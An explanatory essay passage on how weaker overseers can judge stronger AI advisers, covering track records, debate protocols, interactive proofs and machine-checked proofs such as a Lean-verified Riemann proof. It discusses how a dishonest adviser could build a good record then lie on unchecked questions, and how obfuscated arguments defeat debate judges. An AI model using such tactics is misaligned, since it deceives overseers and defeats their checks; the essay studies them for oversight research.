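Copies of a single model can still help detect one another's random errors, since a second copy will often not repeat them. Agreement between copies therefore makes a random error less likely, but it doesn't rule out a mistake that comes from their shared training. Goldman notes that two experts can agree for partly separate reasons if they base their beliefs on separate experiments. Two copies that run separate experiments could also agree for partly separate reasons, although they might both misread the results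 in the same way.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may treat experts as independent until they have evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person. His objection applies at least as well to AI models, many of which learn from much of the same text.

Goldman treats appraisals and qualifications as another kind of agreement, since examiners pass students who share their methods and basic beliefs. It is sensible to ask several doctors about a cardiologist, but Hardwig points out that the patient is then relying on more experts. Appraisals also require examiners who can recognise good work, and the weakest students in Kruger and Dunning's study were poor at grading other people's tests. Human examiners could test a far more able AI adviser only on questions whose answers they could mark.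 Other AI systems could test it on the rest, but if they are copies of it or closely related models, their approval is little better as evidence than a disciple's approval of his teacher.

Evidence about an expert's interests is more useful, because people can use it without following the expert's reasoning. Goldman cites an analysis of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The developers of an AI model have similar evidence, because they know what they rewarded during training. A model trained on human approval is a little like an expert whose fee depends on how pleased the client is.

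This evidence has gaps. A model may not end up aiming for what its training rewarded. The analysis of cancer research also could reveal a bias only because some studies had a different source of funding. Goldman worries most about biases that affect a whole field, since other experts in the field will share them. If developers train all the available advisers in similar ways, there may be nothing like the nonprofit studies to compare them with.

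### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a layperson can get. He points out that a claim can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another, so a layperson who cannot judge an expert's answer when it is given can sometimes check it later. In 2001, few people could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. Somebody who gets many such predictions right must know something that other people do not. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one effective medicine out of thousands.

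*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether laypeople who try to settle disputes between experts will reliably end up with better-justified beliefs. Goldman himself admits that laypeople often cannot find out the relevant track records. A juror, for example, cannot investigate the expert witnesses. But an overseer can give an AI system thousands of test questions, more than any juror could ask a witness. People can also check whether a predicted eclipse happened, however able the adviser who predicted it.

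An overseer wants to know whether an adviser is right about questions that nobody can check. Suppose the adviser has answered 300 checkable questions without a mistake. If it were wrong 1% of the time, it would have only a 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5% chance of such a run, so its error rate on questions of this kind is probably below 1%. This record supports trust in its answers to uncheckable questions only if the adviser uses the same ability and has the same aims when it answers them.

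An astronomer's record of predicting eclipses is a good reason to believe her about an eclipse in prehistoric times, because she uses the same theory for both, but it is little reason to believe her about the economy. A record can also mislead if the adviser learned from feedback on its answers. Such an adviser had more opportunity to improve on questions that can be checked than on those that can't, so its record on the first kind would make it look better at the second than it is.

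A dishonest adviser could also build a good record on purpose, like a swindler who repays several small loans before asking for a large one. People can guard against this by waiting until the adviser has answered, then choosing some answers at random for a slow, laborious check. If the adviser cannot tell which answers people will check, it cannot save its lies for the others. But this works only for questions that somebody can check. For the rest, we have to assume that the adviser doesn't treat them differently, even though it may be able to tell which they are.

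### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

A track record can justify predicting what an agent will achieve without predicting how. Yudkowsky has argued that we can often make this kind of prediction about agents more intelligent than we are. The article *Vingean uncertainty* explains this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not predict all its moves, but they knew it would try to win.

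A novice watching Deep Blue play a position with 20 legal moves has no idea which is best, and so gives each a 5% chance. A hypothetical second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to the novice's probabilities. The novice's forecast for any single move is the same for both machines, but the novice should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If only two of the 20 moves are good on each of ten turns in a row, RandomBlue will find a good move every time with probability (2/20)¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Deep Blue will usually find one on all ten turns, because it chooses its moves for their effect on the result.

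The novice should also react differently to surprising moves from the two players. If RandomBlue gives up its queen, the move is probably terrible, but if Deep Blue does, the move is probably good for a reason the novice missed.

All of this assumes that Deep Blue is trying to win. A chess hustler may lose the first few games on purpose so that his opponent will agree to play for more money. Suppose a player achieves whatever result he wants with probability *s*, that there is a probability *q* that he wants to lose, and that there are no draws. Then he wins with probability

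*s*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *s*)*q*.

The better the player, the more the prediction depends on knowing his goal. A 10% chance that he wants to lose (*q* = 0.1) reduces a mediocre player's chance of winning only from 60% to 58% (*s* = 0.6), but reduces a brilliant player's from 99% to about 89% (*s* = 0.99). If *q* is one half, both players win half the time, so knowing their skill doesn't help predict the result.

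Similarly, a very able adviser will probably achieve its aim, whether that is to give correct answers or to give answers people accept. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the program, but when a model has learned its behaviour in training, an overseer has to infer its goal, partly from a record that either kind of adviser might have produced.

### Four grandmasters learn from AlphaZero

People can sometimes come to understand a stronger reasoner's methods. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in the program that human players lack and teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

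The researchers compared the lines of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that were stronger in the preferred lines, and treated each as a candidate concept. They kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero played new positions better after training on examples of it. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because those patterns did not distinguish AlphaZero's games well enough from human games.

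Each grandmaster first tried puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles with no explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster suggested a natural bishop move. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn advance weakened the opponent's king, which later allowed AlphaZero to give up its queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that would otherwise have lost the game.

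The experiment had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from easier puzzles or from learning to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept, and it does suggest that the best human experts can sometimes learn to find moves they would have missed. But a solution counted as correct if it matched the move AlphaZero had chosen. The main reason to accept AlphaZero's moves as correct is that it wins, so the experts' learning still rested partly on its track record.

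Other systems may be harder to learn from. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. An explanation in familiar chess terms might therefore leave out much of what determines the network's moves.

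### Choosing among honest and dishonest advisers

A group of amateurs organised two online games to see what happens when some advisers, unlike AlphaZero with the grandmasters, are trying to mislead. In each game, a weak player faced a stronger computer opponent and received advice from three players who were stronger than the computer. One adviser wanted him to win and two wanted him to lose, but he did not know which was which.

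In the first game, the player had a rating of very roughly 800–900, the computer about 1200–1300 and the advisers about 1500–1600. A gap of 400 points means the stronger player should score about 91%. The weak player won, but afterwards he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had talked him out of a poor queen move that the honest adviser had recommended. The player had also rejected the honest adviser's suggestion of a good pawn sacrifice, which everyone else found suspicious. The liars had mostly suggested good moves in the first half of the game to gain trust, and the organiser thought this was a major reason they failed to make him lose.

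In the second game, the player was new to chess and the advisers had ratings of about 1900. Late in the game, one liar suggested capturing a rook. The honest adviser insisted this was a horrible blunder, but time was short and the player took the rook at once. His opponent then took his queen, and he lost. He had identified that liar but had not realised there were two.

The two results fit the idea that a larger gap in skill helps dishonest advisers, since the second player could follow hardly any of the analysis and the advisers had to argue from general principles. But two games are very little evidence, and the second player was also confused about chess notation and had misunderstood how many liars there were. The advisers in both games were ordinary club-level players, so the gap in skill was far smaller than the one between a person and AlphaZero.

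## How a weak questioner can test a strong reasoner

A colour-blind woman has two balls that look exactly alike to her. A friend says that one is red and the other is green. She can test him without relying on his track record or asking anyone else:

1. She holds one ball in each hand and lets him look at them.
2. She turns away and tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she swaps the balls. If it lands tails, she leaves them where they are.
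3. She shows him the balls again and asks whether she swapped them.

If he can see a difference, he will always be right. If the balls look alike to him too, he sees the same thing whether or not she swapped them. His answer then has nothing to do with the coin, and he is right half the time whatever strategy he uses. His chance of getting through *k* rounds without a mistake is

½ × ½ × … × ½ = 2^−*k*.

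This is about 3% after five rounds and 1 in 1,048,576 after 20.

This test is an interactive proof, in which a weaker party, the verifier, questions a stronger party, the prover, and will very probably catch a false claim. Course notes titled *Interactive Proofs* describe it with two coloured discs. In Mathew's 2011 talk of the same name, the verifier brings out one of two apples at a time. In Arora and Barak's textbook *Computational Complexity* (2007), a woman proves that she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi.

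The woman can check her friend's answers because she knows whether she swapped the balls. She learns nothing new about the balls from any single answer, but if he keeps being right, she has evidence that he can tell them apart. The test fails if he can see the coin in a mirror or if she swaps the balls in a pattern he can guess.

After 20 correct answers, she has excellent evidence that he can tell the balls apart, but she has not learned which ball is red. If he had mixed up the two names, he would have passed just as easily. She also doesn't know what red looks like, or even whether the balls differ in colour. He could even pass with two red balls if one had a small scratch that he could see and she could not.

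One in a million is the probability that he would pass if he could not tell the balls apart, not the probability that he is lying. If she first thought the odds were a million to one against him, she should now think they are about even.

### Telling two networks apart

The same test works for a problem in mathematics. A graph is a set of points, some of which are linked to each other. Two graphs count as the same, or *isomorphic*, if we can renumber the points of one to get exactly the other. Six points linked in a ring and six points linked to form two separate triangles are different graphs, even though both have six links and every point has two neighbours.

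If two graphs are the same, the prover can show it by giving the renumbering. It is harder to show that they are different. With 30 points there are about 2.7 × 10³² renumberings to rule out, and when Arora and Barak wrote their textbook, nobody knew of a kind of short written proof that would work for every pair of different graphs. But a verifier can use this procedure:

1. She secretly picks one of the two graphs at random.
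2. She renumbers its points at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. He has to say which graph she started with.

If the graphs are different, the scrambled copy matches only one of them, and a strong enough prover can always tell which. If they are the same, a scrambled copy of one looks just like a scrambled copy of the other, so the prover can only guess. As with the balls, a false claim has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 20 rounds.

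This test establishes more than the one with the balls. Scrambling leaves only the pattern of links to distinguish the two graphs, so the prover can't rely on something like a scratch on a ball. The verifier gets strong evidence for exactly the claim she wanted to test, but she still doesn't understand why it is true, because the prover never has to mention any feature that one graph has and the other lacks.

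Computer scientists have shown how to convert any interactive proof into one in which the prover sees every coin toss, even though both tests seem to depend on keeping the coin secret. The version for graphs relies on counting. If the two graphs are different, twice as many numbered graphs match one or the other as when they are the same (after an adjustment for symmetrical graphs). The verifier openly sets random targets, and the prover can hit them more often when there are more matching graphs to choose from.

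### What random questions make possible

The verifier's randomness matters more than the conversation. If the prover could predict all the verifier's questions, he could write out the whole conversation in advance as a short proof. A predictable verifier can therefore check only problems in NP, the class whose "yes" answers have short proofs.

By asking random questions, a verifier can check answers to any problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length, however long it takes. These include finding perfect play in games with a limited number of moves, and showing that no seating plan satisfies a couple's list of rules. The class of problems that have interactive proofs with an efficient verifier is called IP, and Adi Shamir completed the proof that IP = PSPACE around 1990.

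The main idea is to turn logical rules into arithmetic. Suppose a wedding has two guests, Ann and Ben, and at least one of them must sit at the top table. Let *a* be 1 if Ann sits there and 0 if she doesn't, and let *b* be the same for Ben. The formula

*g*(*a*, *b*) = *a* + *b* − *ab*

gives 1 for each plan that obeys the rule and 0 for the one that breaks it. Adding up its values for all four plans gives 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the number of acceptable plans.

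Now suppose a dishonest prover says there are only 2. The verifier asks him to add up Ben's two options and leave *a* as an unknown. The correct answer is

*g*(*a*, 0) + *g*(*a*, 1) = *a* + 1.

If he sends the real formula, *a* + 1, she tries *a* = 0 and *a* = 1, gets 1 + 2 = 3, and catches him. To pass this check, he has to send a false formula whose two values add up to 2, such as 2*a*. She then picks a random whole number from 0 to 999 for *a*, say 7. No seating plan has *a* = 7, but the arithmetic still works. His formula gives 14, while the real one gives 8, so she catches him. The graphs of *a* + 1 and 2*a* are different straight lines that cross only once, so only one of her 1,000 possible choices would have let him escape.

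With 100 guests and two tables there are 2¹⁰⁰ plans, and the verifier could not add up even those left after she fixes a number for the first guest. Instead, she makes the prover defend his value by giving a formula for the next guest, and repeats this for each remaining guest. (The full version uses remainders after division by a large prime, to keep the numbers short.) A prover who starts with a false total almost certainly has to tell a new lie in every round. By the end, every guest has a random number, and the verifier can work out the last value herself. An honest prover can prove that no seating plan works by using the same method to show that the total is 0.

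The theorem puts no limit on the prover's power. An honest prover with 100 guests may have to add up an astronomical number of plans to answer the verifier's questions. Arora and Barak point out that in many interactive proofs the prover has to do harder calculations than the original question required. The theorem also assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes.

The most important restriction for AI oversight is that the problem must be defined exactly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that consult a "black box", such as a person's judgement. The wedding example suggests why. The verifier could put 7 into the formula, but if the rule were "the bride's mother must like the plan", the verifier could not ask the mother to judge a plan in which "Ann sits at the top table" has the value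 7.

### Debate between two AI systems

A second prover can take the place of the random questions. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on the following game:

1. Two systems see the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
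4. That system wins and the other loses.

The two debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend something false. In one example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They don't list every advantage of each place, because a debate follows a single line of argument. If both sides always choose their strongest point, the judge needs to hear only that line.

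The method also works for questions with exact answers. There are 25 prime numbers below 100. Suppose Alice says there are 26. She has to split her count, and says 15 are below 50 and 11 are from 50 to 99. Bob knows the second figure should be 10, so he challenges it. Alice splits it again, into 6 from 50 to 74 and 5 from 75 to 99, and Bob challenges the 5. Eventually she has to say that a particular number is prime when it isn't, for example 91, and the judge can check that 91 = 7 × 13. The judge only has to do some addition and test one number. For the primes below a trillion, this would take about 40 splits.

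Irving and colleagues proved that debate can in theory settle any question in PSPACE. In the proof, an efficient algorithm stands in for the human judge. The algorithm could answer only questions in P on its own, but it can handle NP by checking a single answer. Each further round of reply and counter-reply extends what it can decide, up to PSPACE if the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve every such problem.

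The judge may not even need to know what the words in an argument mean. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow it down to one step, and the judge can see that the step follows logically from statements both debaters accept, much as a blind person can draw valid conclusions about colours. Irving and colleagues expect readers to be uneasy about this, and ask whether people could judge this way without missing a hidden flaw.

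The PSPACE result assumes *optimal play*, meaning that each debater always makes the best possible statement. With real debaters, whether debate works depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They thought only experiments could show whether this is true in a given setting. They also warned that the debaters must be about equally strong, because a much stronger one might tell lies that the other could not refute.

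### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the debate about primes, Bob needed to know the right count for every range Alice mentioned, not just that 26 was wrong. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this requirement causes serious trouble. They had people debate physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often give a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, but in which neither could find the mistake. They call such arguments *obfuscated arguments*.

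People often know that something is wrong without knowing where. For example, a quick test can show that a very large number is not prime without revealing any of its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime because it has no factor below some number *X* and none from *X* up to its square root. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But if he could always tell which, he could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range, and factoring large numbers is extremely hard.

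A dishonest debater can create the same difficulty on almost any subject. Suppose he wants to defend the false claim that a certain bridge is safe. He picks a statement that nobody can check and that has an even chance of being true, such as that the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is even. He then argues:

1. The digit is even.
2. If the digit is even, the bridge is safe.

In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second is false. So if the digit is even, only claim 2 is false, and if it is odd, only claim 1 is false. The honest debater doesn't know which claim is false, and whichever he disputes, his opponent can split it into two more in a similar way. After 20 rounds of splitting, the complete argument has about a million small claims, only one of which is false. The honest debater has about a one-in-a-million chance of ending up at that claim, so the same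 odds that protected the colour-blind woman here protect the liar.

Barnes and Christiano found that, for all the physics questions they were studying, a dishonest debater could use statements that sound relevant and that an honest debater might well have made. Such statements are more convincing than an argument about bridges that depends on the digits of π, which nobody would fall for.

Both honest and dishonest debaters can object that an opponent's argument is too long to trust, since honest arguments can be long too. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that must all be right. If each step independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the argument has about a 10% chance of containing a mistake. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance, this rises to about 63%. A judge who looks at one step, or even ten, cannot tell these cases apart.

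Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, we can essentially trust only conclusions that they have the resources to verify in full. This corresponds to a class called MA, which is roughly NP with a verifier who can use random numbers, and is much less than PSPACE. They thought the limit would matter in practice because experts are often rightly confident of something without being able to break their reasons into steps a layperson could check. For example, a physicist may trust an approach because it has worked on many similar problems, and this kind of knowledge is hard to defend in a debate.

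### Two ways of dealing with hidden flaws

In doubly-efficient debate, the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, Alice must write out her whole argument in steps that a careful person could check. Bob reads it and points to one step he thinks is wrong. The human judge checks only that step, even if the argument has 100,000 steps and checking them all might take people years. Alice cannot hide a flaw by splitting claims indefinitely, because Bob can go through everything she has written. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest side can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

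They also allow for people disagreeing. Suppose an AI system is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out studies with clear flaws. Alice excludes a study and estimates that three quarters of people would call it flawed. If Bob disputes this, people look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters. This works only if small changes in people's judgements don't add up to a large change in the final answer. The number of human judgements needed then doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. With the constants in their published protocol, a single dispute would take more than eight million judgements even in a favourable case, although they were interested in how the number grows and did not try to make it small.

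This version assumes that the complete argument is short enough for the debaters to write out, and that a person with enough time could confirm every step. It also assumes that AI systems can predict human judgements very accurately, and that those judgements are right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about certain steps.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) look for a method that doesn't require anyone to write out the whole argument. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks an estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and they debate that claim in the same way.

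Bob can now answer the argument about the bridge without finding the flaw, by saying that each of the two claims has a 50% chance of being true. Alice needs both to be true, but like Bob, she doesn't know the digit of π, so she cannot show that either estimate is too low. If neither of them can find a mistake in the estimates, Bob wins. The proof shows that Bob, with not much more computing power than Alice, can find estimates that she cannot distinguish from the truth.

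But Bob can also defeat some good arguments this way. Suppose Alice has a correct argument that needs all 1,000 of its steps. If Bob gives each step a 99.9% chance of being right, and treats the steps as independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right. Each estimate is off by a tenth of a percentage point, an error too small for Alice to prove. She would do better with an argument that still works if some of the steps fail, such as 1,000 safety tests of which any 900 would be enough.

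The 2025 paper therefore requires an argument to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not greatly change the probability of the main one. If Alice cannot find a stable argument for a true claim, she loses. Rejecting false claims does not require stability, so this requirement can lead the method to reject true claims but not to accept false ones. It may still reject a lot of good mathematics, where a single wrong step can ruin a proof. The main guarantees also cover only questions for which a correct "yes" and a correct "no" would each have a proof that someone could check with the help of human judgement. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper contained an error in its definition of stability, which three of the authors found and corrected.

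### When the verifier makes mistakes

The colour-blind woman might forget whether she swapped the balls. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out what happens to an interactive proof when the verifier is a person who sometimes makes mistakes. A language model defends a claim, the person carries out a series of checks, and the person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails. The result depends on two quantities:

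- *q* is the highest chance that a check passes a false claim when the person carries it out correctly.
- *c* is the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly.

The chance that the person makes a mistake is therefore at most 1 − *c*. A false claim fails if the person carries out the check correctly and the check detects the problem, which happens with probability at least *c*(1 − *q*). So the chance that a false claim passes one check is at most

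1 − *c*(1 − *q*),

and the chance that it passes *n* checks is at most this number multiplied by itself *n* times. A true claim passes all *n* checks with probability at least *cⁿ*, if the model always gives adequate answers. Neither result requires the rounds to be independent, as long as *q* and *c* hold in every round, whatever has happened before.

For the test with the balls, *q* = ½, and the bounds are:

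| Chance of doing a check correctly (*c*) | Checks | False claim passes, at most | True claim passes, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 3.1% | 100% |
| 100% | 20 | 1 in 1,049,000 | 100% |
| 99% | 5 | 3.3% | 95% |
| 99% | 20 | 1 in 859,000 | 82% |
| 90% | 5 | 5.0% | 59% |
| 90% | 20 | 1 in 156,000 | 12% |

Human error hardly weakens the test's protection against false claims, but it makes the test much more likely to reject true ones. If the woman makes a mistake in one round out of ten, she could reject an honest friend 88% of the time over 20 rounds.

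She could fix this by accepting a less than perfect score. Arora and Barak describe repeating an interactive proof and going by the majority of the results, and she could do the same with a stricter threshold. If she accepts her friend's claim when he passes at least 16 of 20 rounds, she would accept a false claim at most 1.9% of the time and a true one at least 95.7% of the time, even with a 10% chance of error in each round.

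A larger difficulty is finding checks that are likely to expose a false claim. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a language model that produces a conference schedule along with a claim that it has no conflicts. With ten sessions, the schedule must meet 100 requirements, such as keeping two sessions with the same speaker from overlapping. If the organiser checks one requirement at random and the schedule has a single conflict, the check misses it 99 times out of 100, so *q* = 0.99. With *c* = 0.9, the chance that a bad schedule passes is 1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991 per check. A schedule must pass 332 checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad one below 5%, but the guaranteed chance that a good schedule passes them all is practically zero. Checking all 100 requirements once would be far better.

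Random checks work much better when a single error affects many possible checks. Suppose a model has multiplied two 20 × 20 matrices (tables of numbers). Redoing this by hand takes 8,000 multiplications. A method that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977 instead multiplies a random column of 0s and 1s by the two original matrices in turn, and separately by the claimed answer, then compares the results. This takes only 1,200 multiplications. If even one number in the claimed answer is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so *q* is again ½.

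Zhang and colleagues compare five of these checks with one full multiplication. They aim to accept wrong answers at most 5% of the time and reject correct ones at most 10% of the time. They assume that a person would do the full multiplication correctly with probability 0.938, so this method could accept a wrong answer 6.2% of the time, which is over the 5% limit. The five short checks meet both targets, accepting wrong answers at most 3.3% of the time and rejecting correct ones at most 8.9% of the time. Four checks would accept too many wrong answers, and six would reject too many correct ones.

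This comparison depends on guesses about how hard each task is for people. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as Zhang and colleagues assume, it would meet both targets too. They did not test any people, and *c* would be hard to measure because it has to hold for whatever the model outputs. A model could answer every question truthfully but present the evidence in a way that makes people more likely to misread it. An average success rate measured with a cooperative model would not show how often people make mistakes with a misleading one.

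## Knowing that a proof is correct without understanding it

People make mistakes when they do long checks by hand, but computers hardly ever do. Since 1976, mathematicians have accepted some theorems because a computer did checking that no person could do. In November 2026, they accepted the Riemann hypothesis, long the most famous open problem in mathematics, on the same basis.

### A proof that nobody can read through

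Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, almost a century after Kempe published his faulty proof. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would be the smallest. Appel and Haken showed that this map would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand particular arrangements of countries. For each arrangement, a computer showed that any map containing it can be coloured with four colours if all smaller maps can. Since all maps smaller than the smallest exception can be coloured with four colours, the exception could be too, so no exception exists. The computer's part took more than a thousand hours, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

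The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem gave mathematicians a new kind of mathematical knowledge. Earlier proofs had been *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician could look over the whole argument and check it. Nobody could survey the computer's part of this proof. Mathematicians believed it because of the computer's output, and they trusted that output because of what they knew about engineering and physics. Tymoczko concluded that their knowledge of the theorem rested partly on something like an experiment.

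Tymoczko compared relying on a computer to a story about Martian mathematicians, one of whom is a genius called Simon. Simon's proofs become too long for anyone else to follow, and the others begin to accept "Simon says" as a reason in their own proofs. He thought the two kinds of reliance have the same form, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

The main reply to the charge that mathematics became empirical in 1976 is that mathematicians have always relied on fallible processes. Someone who reads a hundred-page proof has to trust their memory and their notes. Kempe's proof was surveyable, and mathematicians still missed the mistake in it. The philosopher Paul Teller added in 1980 that surveying is how people check whether they have a proof, not part of what makes something a proof. If he is right, computers changed how mathematicians check proofs but not what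 proofs are. This reply is a good one, but a mathematician who surveys a proof often also learns why the theorem is true, and nobody learns that from a computer's report.

There was also a practical worry that Appel and Haken's program might contain a mistake. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts how Georges Gonthier dealt with this in 2005 by completing a formal proof of the theorem. A formal proof spells out every step, down to rules like "from *A* and 'if *A* then *B*', conclude *B*". A small program called a kernel checks that each step follows one of the rules. The kernel contains nothing about maps, so mathematicians can use the same one for every theorem, and a mistake in it has many chances to be noticed.

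Until recently, formal proofs took a great deal of work. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the one grocers use for oranges. The referees were reportedly only "99% certain" of it, because they could not check all the computer calculations. A formal version of that proof took about 20 years of human labour and about 500,000 lines, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). In 2026, AI systems began to do this work on a large scale. Most of them use Lean, a language and program for writing and checking formal proofs, and its shared library, Mathlib, which contains nearly 300,000 theorems.

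The mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own theorems and challenged others to verify it in Lean. Johan Commelin's team verified it with only minor corrections and without fully understanding the proof, according to slides on Lean's website (2026).

Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had written a long paper that claimed to settle a well-known problem about magic squares. A reviewer suspected a hidden mistake but did not look for it, and advised him to formalise the argument. Fukui had never written any Lean, but with AI agents typing most of the code, he found that the whole argument depended on a claim he had never proved. The doctor who sent Denjoy a proof of the parallel postulate had also missed a mistake in his own work, but he needed Denjoy to find it.

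### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function. For a number *s* greater than 1, this is the endless sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

For example, ζ(2) = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the function to all complex numbers except 1. A complex number has the form *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1 and *a* is its real part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. Riemann hypothesized that every other zero has real part ½.

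These zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A formula that goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss predicts about 37,607,950,000 primes below a trillion. The true number is 37,607,912,018, so the formula is off by only about 38,000. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error for primes up to *x* is less than √*x* × ln *x* ÷ 8π for every *x* from 2,657 upwards. For a trillion, this limit is about 1.1 million. Without the hypothesis, mathematicians could not rule out much larger errors for larger *x*.

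Levent Alpöge, who works as a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It also proves a more general version about a family of similar functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions.

Alpöge published the proof as 175,187 Lean files, along with a four-page note that did not contain it. He had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument, and he thought it would be wrong to post an enormous document that nobody could read. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The Lean files had 17,374,215 lines. Reading them at five seconds per line, eight hours every day, would take more than eight years.

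### What the Lean community certified

Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about any theorem that comes with Lean code, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that Alpöge's proof passed on all four:

1. *The formal statement is correct.* Alpöge's main theorem uses a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, and that experts in Lean and number theory had examined.
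2. *The code compiles.* Dozens of people ran all the files through Lean without errors, and each got the same exported proof.
3. *The code proves that statement.* Volunteers wrote a separate file containing the statement and importing only Mathlib. Two independent programs compared it with the theorem that Alpöge's code proves, and found that they matched exactly.
4. *The proof is valid.* Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

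The third check is needed even after the first because Lean lets users redefine even the whole numbers. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that someone can therefore appear to prove Fermat's Last Theorem while proving something else.

Lean users can also declare an axiom, which is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Someone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line by declaring it an axiom. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists every axiom that Alpöge's theorems depend on, and the only ones are Lean's three standard axioms.

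Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also published the 62-gigabyte exported proof. One checker at first reached its step limit on five of the files, but accepted them when he raised the limit. An older version of another checker gave no result because it could not handle one kind of definition that the proof uses. The newer version accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat these checks without knowing any number theory.

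### The lines that people have to read

The programs cannot establish that the theorem Alpöge proved is the one Riemann had in mind. People have to judge that, but they have very little to read. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts 19 lines of statements, or 24 with the list of axioms. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version of the hypothesis is about every complex number *s* that meets three conditions:

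- ζ(*s*) = 0
- *s* is not −2, −4, −6 or any later number in this series
- *s* ≠ 1

The theorem is that the real part of any such *s* is ½. Without the second condition, *s* = −2 would be a counterexample.

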